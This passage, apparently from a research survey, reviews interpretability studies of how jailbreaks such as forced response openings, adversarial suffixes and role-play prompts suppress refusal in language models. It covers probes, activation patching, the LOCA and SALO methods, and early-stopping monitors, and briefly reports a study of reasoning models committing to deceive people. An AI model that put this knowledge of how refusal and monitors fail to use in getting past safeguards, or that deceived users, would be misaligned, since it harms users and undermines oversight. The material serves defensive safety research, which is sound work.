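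There are two main ways to reconcile the findings. The first sentence may set the direction of the chain, and the suppression heads may use the chain's content to block a refusal at the end. Or the model may have been heading for compliance since the first sentence, in which case the plateau shows only that the topic is harmful. Excuses in the middle of the chain could contribute in either case. Yong and Bach found that such sentences moved activations towards compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal that stays intact until the closing tokens.

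### An experiment to separate the two readings

As a first step, researchers could take harmful requests that the distilled Llama model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and train a probe at each position to distinguish the two outcomes. The probes couldn't rely on the topic, because both outcomes would come from the same requests. If chains that end in compliance still looked like refusals until the closing tokens, that would support the late-loss reading. If the two groups separated after the first sentence and stayed apart, the plateau probably reflected the topic.

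The decisive test would be to switch off the suppression heads only at the closing tokens, keeping the text of a complying chain and all earlier activations fixed, and then sample many answers. Many of the answers should become refusals if the heads were blocking a refusal there, but most should stay harmful if the chain had already led the model to comply. To test whether the heads act early instead, researchers would switch them off only while the model writes the first sentence, then let it continue normally. Refusals might return in both tests, which would mean the outcome depends on the opening but can still be reversed at the end.

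Both versions would need two controls that the attack success rates lack, random heads and harmless requests. If the model also refused harmless requests, the intervention would merely be pushing it towards refusal in general.

*SafeDepth* (2026) shows that changing the activation at one position can have a specific effect. The researchers replaced one activation at the last token of a prompt about software vulnerabilities with the corresponding activation from a harmful request. The model began with something like a refusal, then explained how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random vector of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening. Because the model still answered, a test of the refusal cliff would have to judge complete responses, not just their first words.

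## Whether activations reveal the step where reasoning fails

A refusal probe predicts a choice that soon becomes visible in the text. Failed reasoning is harder to detect because a solution can reach a point where it can no longer succeed, and the text may not show it. Finding that point by resampling requires generating many continuations at every step, whereas a probe would need only one pass over the solution. Subhnil and colleagues tested several probes on Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, comparing each probe with the strongest baseline they could find that did not use activations.

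### Three kinds of wrong solution

To get labels, they split each chain of thought into steps of at least 400 tokens and used continuations to estimate V_t, the success probability after step t. From these estimates they computed V\*_t, the highest success probability at step t or any later step, which they call the *best reachable value*. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. The kind of failure depends on where V\* first reaches the threshold of 0.1 or less:

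- In a *capability gap*, V\* is already that low at step 0.
- If V\* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less partway through, the step where this happens is the *unrecoverable step*.
- In a *near miss*, V\* stays above 0.1 to the end, although the answer is wrong.

Here are three invented solutions with five steps each:

| Solution | Value | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
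|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | V | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | V\* | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | V | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | V\* | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | V | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C | V\* | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Solution A shows a capability gap. In solution B, the success probability drops to 0.06 at step 2 but recovers to 0.31 at step 3, so the unrecoverable step is step 4. Solution C is a near miss, because it ended in a wrong answer but a quarter of the new continuations from its last step succeed.

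The models attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times. The 4B model produced 28,699 wrong solutions and the 8B model produced 24,871. Of the 4B model's wrong solutions, 56% were capability gaps, 39% had an unrecoverable step and 5% were near misses. For the 8B model, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%.

These labels are noisy. The researchers sampled eight continuations after steps 0, 1 and 2 and then after every second step, and later used 16 at some of those points. One success in 16 gives 0.06, which is below the threshold, but one in eight gives 0.125, which is above it. If the true success probability were only 2% at each of the last ten sampled steps, eight continuations at each would produce at least one success about 80% of the time. A single success would make the unrecoverable step appear later than it was, or make the solution count as a near miss, unless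 the researchers sampled again at the step where it occurred.

The continuations were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could run to about 16,000. Some capability gaps may therefore be problems that the model could have solved with more tokens. Bulut found the same distortion in another resampling study.

### What a correctness probe misses

The main probe, the *confidence probe*, learns only from whether each final answer was right. It reads activations from two of the model's layers, at one position per step, and estimates the chance that the solution is correct. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B. Using activations improved the predictions, but by less than the 0.05 minimum the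 researchers had set in advance.

They counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of wrong solution | Missed at 4B | Missed at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% cutoff. About four in five solutions were right, so a well-calibrated probe rarely scores one below 50%. The gap in miss rates between solutions with an unrecoverable step and near misses is more informative. At 8B, the probe missed solutions with an unrecoverable step 12.5 percentage points more often, even after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, solution length, the position of the answer and V\* at step 0. At 4B the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had chosen as the smallest effect worth counting. The gap may arise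 because a solution past its unrecoverable step has often settled on a wrong answer, and so looks much like a solution that has settled on a right one.

However, the *combined probe* reversed this order. It read the same activations, but for wrong solutions it learned from the estimated success probabilities. At 8B, the confidence probe scored a random solution with an unrecoverable step higher than a random near miss 76% of the time, while the combined probe did so 40% of the time. The labels probably explain part of the reversal. By definition, the success probability at the last sampled step is above 0.1 in a near miss and at or below 0.1 in a solution with an unrecoverable step, so the combined probe learns to score near misses higher. The probes also differed in how they weighted the steps and whether they could look ahead, so Subhnil and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the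 labels alone. Whatever the cause, a probe's ranking of failures is poor evidence of how the model represents them.

The confidence probe barely distinguishes capability gaps from solutions with an unrecoverable step. A separate classifier did somewhat better using a transcoder, which re-expresses part of a layer's computation as a very large set of features, only a few of them active at once. At 8B, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline without activations. At 4B, the figures were 0.667 and 0.618. But the classifier needs a complete solution already known to be wrong, and it doesn't locate the failure.

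### Probes against a rule based on length

Unrecoverable steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared the probes with a *length rule*, which always guesses the same fraction of the way through. For a solution of L steps, the rule predicts step f × (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number, where f is chosen using other problems. If f is 0.75, it predicts step 15 for a 21-step solution.

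They tested three probes for locating the step:

- The *pointer probe* learns from the labelled unrecoverable steps and reads the whole solution before choosing a step.
- The *value probe* learns the success probability at each step. The researchers then apply the definition of the unrecoverable step to its predictions.
- The *final-label probe* learns only from final answers, and its guess is the step where its predicted value drops most.

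A guess counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled step. The table shows the share of correct guesses for probes that used only activations.

| Probe and model | Solutions tested | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer, 4B, separately labelled set | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value, 4B | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label, 4B | 205–242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% |
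| Value, 8B | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length rule. The pointer probe came closest, but it scored lower than the rule in all ten runs on the larger set and all five on the smaller one. Predicting a success probability of zero at every step would have given a smaller average error than the value probe's estimates did.

The confidence probe doesn't reveal the step either. For the 8B model, its predicted chance of a right answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than elsewhere in the solution. But it was only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position, so most of the drop comes from the step being late in the solution. For the 4B model, there was no detectable difference from steps in a similar position.

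A partial exception was an *ensemble* that averaged the predictions of five pointer probes. It beat the length rule by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.0), or about 60 more of the 2,289 solutions. These probes had also learned to predict the kind of failure, with extra weight on the rarer kinds. With equal weights, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. The pointer probe and the length rule also disagreed on about a third of the solutions, and each was right about equally often. So the activations probably contain some information about the failure's location that length doesn't provide, but not much that these probes could use.

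Noisy labels may hide more of the signal in the activations, and Subhnil and colleagues think this is the main limitation of their result. Labels based on 16 continuations agreed with a more heavily sampled reference about 75% of the time, and labels based on eight agreed about 64% of the time. For about half of the solutions, they also took the activations meant to represent the final step from an earlier step. They tested only solutions to hard mathematics problems, generated by two sizes of one model family.

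The steps are also long. A guess counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the right one, and that range can cover five steps, or at least 2,000 tokens. Even a perfect score would therefore not identify a sentence, let alone a cliff token.

Resampling at selected steps scored much higher, but its score isn't comparable with a probe's because the search used the same estimates that had produced the labels. It sampled an average of 6.6 points per solution and came within two steps of the label 80% of the time.

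### The step depends on what happens later

Even with better labels, a monitor that runs while the model is writing a solution would still lack information needed to identify the unrecoverable step. That step depends on success probabilities at later steps, which the model hasn't written yet.

Suppose two solutions have the same first six steps, and the success probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05 at step 6. In the first solution, it stays near zero, so step 6 is the unrecoverable step. In the second, the model checks its work, and the success probability climbs to 0.40 at step 9. The model then makes a new mistake and fails for good at step 11, so the unrecoverable step is step 11. Because the text and activations are identical through step 6, no probe that reads only that far can give the right answer for both solutions.

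Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. A probe can recover V\*_t exactly from the prefix only if all wrong solutions that continue from that prefix have the same V\*_t, apart from cases with probability zero. Otherwise some error is unavoidable, and the smallest possible mean squared error is the average variance of V\*_t given the prefix. Suppose 90% of wrong solutions from a prefix have a V\* of 0.05 and the other 10% have 0.40. The best single estimate is 0.085, with a typical error of about 0.1. A monitor using this estimate would classify all of these solutions as unrecoverable and be wrong about 10% of them.

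The *identifiability argument* does not explain the poor scores in the table, because the pointer and value probes read complete solutions and could use activations from the later steps. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much V\* varies among solutions with the same prefix. If V\* rarely varies, the unavoidable error is small.

The argument also doesn't apply to the ordinary success probability V_t, which depends only on the prefix, or to a sudden change in it. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used such a change to find where reasoning models commit to deceiving someone. The models had an incentive to mislead while playing a card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving investment advice, selling used cars or negotiating a job offer. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from each chosen prefix and marked a sentence if it raised the chance of deception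 by more than 0.3. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive chains of thought contained such a sentence, depending on the model. On average, the first one came 57% to 67% of the way through.

They then trained classifiers on four of the settings to detect these sentences in the fifth. Word cues transferred poorly, but changes in how the model's attention was distributed over the earlier text still worked. This suggests that internal signals can help locate a change when its definition depends only on the text so far. The contrast with Subhnil and colleagues could have several causes, however, because Merrill and Srivastava also used more continuations, divided the text into single sentences, and studied deception rather than mistakes.

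The first incorrect step is another target that doesn't depend on the future. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for it by detecting unusual changes in the activations from one step to the next. One version of their detector uses the correct steps of the same solution as a reference. It worked across different models and datasets, but someone has to label those steps first, which gives away part of the answer. A version that needs no labels beat other methods on data like its training data, but its performance collapsed on other data. Even a perfect detector of this kind might miss the unrecoverable step, which may not be the first incorrect one.

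### Signs of failure from the first step

Activations can predict failure long before any visible error, which makes them less useful for finding the step where the reasoning failed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell wrong solutions from right ones on competition mathematics problems. Using only the activation from the first reasoning step, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.80 at the end of the solution. The gap between its scores for right and wrong solutions was largest at the first step in that model, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the solution in the 7-billion-parameter version.

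A classifier that read only the words of the first step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors but conceals them. But the activation also contains information about the problem, which the text classifier did not see, so the probe may partly be detecting hard problems. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces this concern. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in some attempts but not others, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones.

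The signal was of little use for improving answers. When Yuan and colleagues picked the solution with the lowest error score out of 12, Qwen2.5-3B got 62% of the problems right, compared with 75% for majority voting. Attempts to change the activations either barely raised accuracy or made the output incoherent. A probe can therefore predict failure without identifying when the reasoning fails or what would fix it.

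### Refusals and wrong answers before the first token

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared wrong answers with refusals, in which the model said it didn't know. Kazei tested three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ended. Kazei trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt and compared them with classifiers that used only the question and its category.

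The probe was 89.4% accurate at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, 7.4 percentage points above the best question-only classifier. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and an inconclusive 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen refused only questions about recent events, so Kazei also compared these refusals with wrong answers to such questions alone, and the margin rose to 9.6 points. A probe that predicted whether Qwen's answer would be correct beat the best question-only classifier by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

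The refusal signal was strongest in Qwen's last layer, just before the model computes the token scores. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe is largely detecting the opening word. Pushing the activation along this direction could make every wrong answer open with refusal words, but only about 30% of them became refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activation had much the same effect.

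Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen's last layer and found several linked to refusal, but no comparable marker for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topics and phrasing. Kazei argues that a model's activations must represent a refusal because the model decides to refuse, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on facts outside the model.

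This is a plausible reason why refusals might be easier to find than reasoning errors, but it isn't a general rule. On two public sets of trivia questions, Llama's correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points. When Kazei removed the refusals, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. A separate probe for refusals beat its baselines by 18.4 and 25.4 points. Llama's activations therefore contain information about both refusal and correctness, and one isn't just a by-product of the other. Kazei suggests this comes from Llama's extra training on factual accuracy. All these probes read a single position before a short answer, so they can't show when a long chain of thought goes wrong.

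### Do different refusals share a signal?

Kazei did not test whether the signal for "I don't know" is also the one for refusing a harmful request, and other studies disagree about whether it is. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four similar requests: one unanswerable, one harmful, and an acceptable version of each. In six models, the direction from acceptable to unanswerable requests and the direction from acceptable to harmful ones had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on the harmful requests classified the unanswerable ones with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful ones. The two kinds of refusal separated mainly in the last layers, where refusals of harmful requests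 were associated with words such as "privacy" and "illegal", and refusals of unanswerable ones with words about what is currently available. They suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests, 0.16 between those for missing knowledge and ambiguous questions, and 0.09 between those for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. These values are small, but the cosine similarity of two random directions in a space of that size would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Aaliyan (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, also found that abstention and refusal do not depend on the same dominant direction.

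The choice of requests may explain part of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only requests that all six models refused, paired with acceptable versions that all six answered. Their directions therefore include whatever prepares the model to refuse. Itai and colleagues grouped requests by whether the model *should* decline, and Qwen3-4B often tried to answer the ambiguous ones. Their directions may reflect the reasons for declining more than the upcoming refusal. Itai and colleagues also compared directions from slightly different layers, while Son and colleagues reported the layer where the directions matched most closely.

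## Changing activations at one position to test whether refusal fails there

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and instructed it to withhold the right one. A linear probe identified the right answer from the activations every time, yet the model never gave it. To find out what a refusal depends on, researchers therefore have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

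### How activation patching works

In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on a reference prompt, such as a harmful request that it refuses, and store the activations. They then run it on a second prompt, such as a jailbreak containing the same request. They overwrite the activation at a chosen token and layer with the stored one and let the model continue. If it now refuses, the change at that position was enough to restore refusal.

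A narrower version changes the activation along only one direction. If h is the current activation, h_ref the stored one and v a direction of length 1, the new activation is

h − (v·h)v + (v·h_ref)v

With h = (3, 1), h_ref = (−1, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 1). The first number comes from the reference run and the second stays as it was. Researchers can also add a fixed amount of a direction without a reference run.

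A successful patch doesn't prove that refusal failed at that position, just as getting a correct answer by copying an activation didn't show where the arithmetic went wrong. A failed patch is also inconclusive, because the change may have been too narrow. Liu and colleagues copied activations from runs in which Qwen2.5-7B followed an instruction to refuse into runs in which it answered the same question. Copying them only at the last token of the prompt produced no refusals, and half of the responses still gave the right answer. Copying them at the last three tokens produced refusals in 84% of cases and no right answers.

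A control experiment replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Copying the activations at one position was then enough to produce the wrong answer every time, so the need to copy several positions to produce a refusal is not a general weakness of patching. However, the model was refusing ordinary questions because the prompt told it to, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

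### Restoring the harm signal during a response

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested positions under an attack that fixes the opening of the response. Most of the tests used 100 harmful requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model refused all the requests without the attack, but only 3% with it.

This attack adds text only after the prompt. A language model computes each activation from the current token and earlier ones, so the attack cannot change any activation in the prompt. At the prompt's last token, a probe for harmful requests averaged 0.975 on harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.055 on harmless ones. The model had therefore represented these requests as harmful before the attack could have any effect.

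Kwon then added the probe's *harm direction*, which separates harmful from harmless requests, to layer 12 activations during the response. The test covered 22 tokens, four in the forced opening and 18 after it, so the first half includes the opening and about seven tokens that the model generated itself.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength at each token | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
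| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Start of the response only | 1 | 9% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other token | 1 | 1% |
| Every other token | 2 | 48% |

Doubling the intervention's strength in the second half of the window matched the total amount applied across the whole window at normal strength, but restored almost no refusals. Applying it at half strength across the whole window matched the total for the first half at normal strength, but restored none. The result therefore depends on where the intervention is applied and how strong it is at each token, not just on the total amount.

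The timing fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that most of the loss of refusal comes within the first five harmful tokens. But the "second half" covers only roughly the eighth to the eighteenth generated token, so the test gives little evidence about the later parts of a long answer.

In a further test with 60 requests, restoring most refusals required adding the direction to both the forced opening and the generated tokens. Adding it only to generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals. Adding it to the forced opening and the first generated token restored 10%, and extending it through the first half restored 57%. The effect also varied with the attack, from 86% for a very short forced opening to 6–12% for a long and specific one.

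### What the controls rule out

A disturbance unrelated to harm might also interrupt a harmful response, so Kwon compared the harm direction with 24 random directions of the same size, all perpendicular to it. Over the whole response, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals in this run, while the random directions restored 14% on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 22 to 46 points. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%. The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but not all of the 48% can be attributed to it.

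When Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the response with the average activation from harmful prompts, the model refused every request. But in a second control, replacing it with the average from *harmless* prompts also produced 100% refusals. The replacement had stopped the model from continuing the forced opening, and the model had gone back to refusing. How important this position seems therefore depends on the intervention, since adding the harm direction there restored only 9% of refusals.

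The third control, a base model, helped to explain why the forced opening suppresses refusals so strongly. Kwon blocked the first nine generated tokens from attending to the forced opening, so that they could not draw information from it directly. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had no such effect, and neither did blocking the attention of later tokens.

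Cutting the same connection in the base model, which has had no safety training, reduced harmful responses from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left them at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Most of the forced opening's effect therefore seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. This counts against the claim that the attack works mainly by suppressing a dedicated refusal mechanism, which recovers once the connection is cut, though the earlier results alone were consistent with that claim. Kwon also found a small effect specific to the chat model, in which more of the probability taken away from compliance went to refusal words.

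Kwon restored more refusals by using the full difference between two average activations, one from early in plain responses and one from early in attacked ones. Adding this difference over the first half of the response restored refusal for 74 of 100 new requests, compared with none for a random vector of the same size. On harmless requests under the same attack, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. But the plain responses were refusals, so the difference includes whatever the model computes while writing refusal words. The result therefore shows that an early change can restore refusal, but is weaker evidence about what the attack had removed.

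The main results held in Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, the attack was weaker and left 24% of refusals intact. Blocking early attention to the opening still reduced harmful content in the Qwen model, but didn't raise its refusal rate. The evidence for restoring refusal at an early position therefore comes mostly from very small models.

### Refusing harmless requests too

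A change can also restore refusal by making the model refuse harmless requests too. In Kwon's tests, adding the harm direction only during the response made the model refuse 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at the same strength to every token, including those in the prompt, raised these figures to 58% and 40%. This also changed the activations that represent the request, so the model began to represent harmless requests as harmful.

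In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this problem systematically. They collected 50 harmful requests that each of several models had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. They then applied four methods that change activations to restore refusal. The table gives results for two of the models.

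| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful refused | Qwen2.5-3B: harmless not refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Gemma-3-4B: harmless not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.1% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AST, which always adds a refusal direction | 95.6% | 66.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST, which adds it only after certain activation patterns | 82.5% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaSteer, which varies the strength by prompt | 87.9% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
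| AlphaSteer, which learns limits meant to protect harmless requests | 92.5% | 94.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% |

AST and AdaSteer worked equally well on harmful requests to Gemma, but AST also made the model refuse more than 70% of similar harmless prompts. A general knowledge test may not reveal this damage. With CAST, Gemma's score on such a test fell by only half a point, while the share of harmless prompts it didn't refuse fell by 22 points. An experiment meant to locate a failed refusal therefore needs harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

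### LOCA: searching for a small set of changes

Kwon chose the positions to test in advance. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, April 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that searches for the positions in each jailbreak separately. LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features much as a transcoder does for part of a layer's computation. Each feature has a direction, and researchers can often interpret the feature from the texts that activate it.

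The method starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers.

1. It matches the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping tokens of the original request to fit the jailbreak's length. The fixed tokens that the chat format adds after every request match one to one.
2. It measures the KL divergence between the model's first-token probabilities for the original request and for the jailbreak.
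3. For every token and feature in a chosen layer, it estimates how much copying that feature's value from the original would reduce the divergence.
4. It makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

The estimate in step 3 is

(g·v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak)·v)

where v is the feature's direction and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the divergence changes as the jailbreak activation changes. Suppose g·v is −0.8 for one feature and the original activation is 1.5 higher along it. The estimated change in the divergence is −1.2. If another feature gives 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5, LOCA changes the first one. It then has to recalculate, because that change may have made the second one unnecessary.

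On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers to restore the first token of the refusal. At the layers where it generally succeeded on other models, it averaged about 9 changes for Gemma-3-27B, 10 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison, usually failed even with 20 changes. One came from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025), which found that harm and refusal have separate features and that the harm features influence the refusal features. Both earlier methods averaged part of their estimate over all tokens and chose all 20 changes at once. In a test on Gemma-2, LOCA also did worse when Kumar and Ahuja modified it to do those two things.

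The positions it chose depended on the layer. In layer 3 of the Llama model, most were in the request. In layer 7 there was no strong preference. By layer 15, most were among the fixed tokens after the request, and nearly all the rest were punctuation marks within the request. We would expect this if the model gradually moves information from the request to the tokens just before the response. A claim that refusal fails at a certain token of the prompt is therefore incomplete without the layer.

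In one role-play jailbreak, two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests, at the fixed token that introduces the assistant's response. The other weakened a feature associated with requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the jailbreak had made the request resemble a harmless programming task. In layer 3, the same jailbreak took five changes, which were harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet the model then began to refuse.

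LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal. For 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the original and jailbroken responses already began with the same word, so this test can't distinguish refusal from compliance for them. On 50 Llama jailbreaks, a judge read the full responses after 20 changes and found fewer successful jailbreaks with LOCA than with the earlier methods. This result supports the comparison between methods, but not the claim that six changes are enough to restore a complete refusal. LOCA also chooses the best single change at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

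Matching the request's tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the original request carry similar safety information. If so, it hardly matters which of those tokens supplies the replacement activations, though the choice of position in the jailbreak may matter. Given Kwon's result with harmless replacements, it would be useful to test whether activations from a harmless prompt could also restore the refusal.

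### SALO: an earlier refusal pattern

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones to see which positions could cause a refusal. This method shows where a refusal signal is strong enough to change the output, but it doesn't repair a jailbreak.

They used 40 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake", and copied one token's activations in three neighbouring layers at a time. Copying tokens before that word had no effect, since their activations are the same in both prompts. Copying the harmful word worked even in early layers. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the next token or so, which might be only a question mark. It weakened at later tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt.

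A larger test with 160 pairs compared the token after the harmful word with the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in over 60% of cases at the best layers, versus about 30% for the last token. When Hu and colleagues copied activations at six tokens at a time, the last position did about as well as the other. But the prompts were short, so those six tokens often included the ones just after the harmful word.

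Hu and colleagues used these results to design a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). It takes the activations of all the prompt's tokens in about ten middle layers, applies small filters that cover three layers and two to five neighbouring tokens, and keeps each filter's strongest response. A classifier then decides whether the prompt is harmful. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks, and set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of a set of harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful.

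| Model and detector | Forced opening | Added suffix | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SALO | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |

To check whether the signal survives better at earlier tokens, Hu and colleagues tried a detector that measured a fixed refusal direction at the last token only. On Qwen, it caught 50% of plain harmful requests but none with an adversarial suffix, while SALO caught 88% of those with a suffix. This is what we would expect if the suffix suppresses the refusal signal at the end of the prompt but not earlier. On Llama, the last-token detector caught 0.4% of requests with a suffix, but this result is less clear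 because the detector caught only 13% of plain requests.

Part of SALO's success could also come from the format of the attacks. Another simple detector, which averaged the activations over all tokens, flagged every attack in all three families but at most 32% of plain harmful requests, and did no better than chance at separating harmful from harmless prompts. It was probably reacting to the length or style of the attacks. A test with harmless requests in the same formats, like the one Park and colleagues used to calibrate their margin, would show whether SALO also reacts to these features. SALO may also be detecting a harmful topic without any refusal forming. The same doubt applies to the plateau before the refusal cliff.

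### Attacks on the prompt and attacks on the response

If an attack alters only the response, the failure must come after the prompt. LOCA would have nothing to change within the prompt, because h_original − h_jailbreak would be zero at every prompt token. A monitor that reads only the prompt's activations would also give the same result with and without the attack. Using only those activations, Kwon's probe flagged every attacked request and no ordinary harmless ones, but it was less reliable on harmful requests worded differently from its training data.

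If the attack alters the prompt, the failure can begin before the model writes anything. How much the added text can change the request's representation depends on where it is placed. A suffix comes after the request and can't change the activations of the request's own tokens, so a detector that reads those tokens is protected in the same way as Kwon's probe. A role-play introduction comes before the request and can change all of those activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that compares the activations of the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it, and shifts the features that differ. On four models and 13 attacks, the defence balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as methods that work on the activations directly.

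A model can still detect harm in an altered prompt. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attacks suppress some attention heads while others stay active, and that the refusal direction remains active in the middle layers. In such cases, the failure lies in how the harm signal reaches the tokens that determine the response.

These differences affect which method can find the failure. Resampling from successive points in the response can show when a forced opening makes refusal unlikely, but after an altered prompt, refusal may already be unlikely at the first token. Checking this with the compliance–refusal margin at that token takes little compute.

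One kind of failure can also lead to the other. An altered prompt may lead the model to write a compliant opening, which could then keep it complying much as a forced opening does. To test this, researchers could let the model write several tokens of a harmful response, use LOCA's changes to undo the prompt's effect, and then let the model continue from those tokens. If it kept complying, but refused when researchers made the same changes before the first token, its own opening would have replaced the prompt as the cause.

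## Stopping or retraining a model at the located position

A developer can halt the response at the located position or train the model to behave differently there. Either intervention also tests whether the position matters. If it does, intervening there should work better than intervening elsewhere, without making the model refuse harmless requests or lose other abilities. Few studies compare positions and also check for both side effects.

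### Halting a response after five tokens

Park and colleagues built a stopping rule on the compliance–refusal margin, which compares the scores of compliance and refusal words. Because failed jailbreaks tend to lean towards refusal early, the rule ends the response and substitutes a standard refusal if the margin has not fallen below zero at any of the first five tokens. Across the study's 12 combinations of model and attack, the rule cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

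| Attack family | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 55.0% → 8.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 38.3% → 0.0% | 57.9% → 3.3% |
| Suffix | 8.3% → 1.7% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 76.7% → 8.3% | 33.3% → 11.7% | 43.8% → 18.8% |
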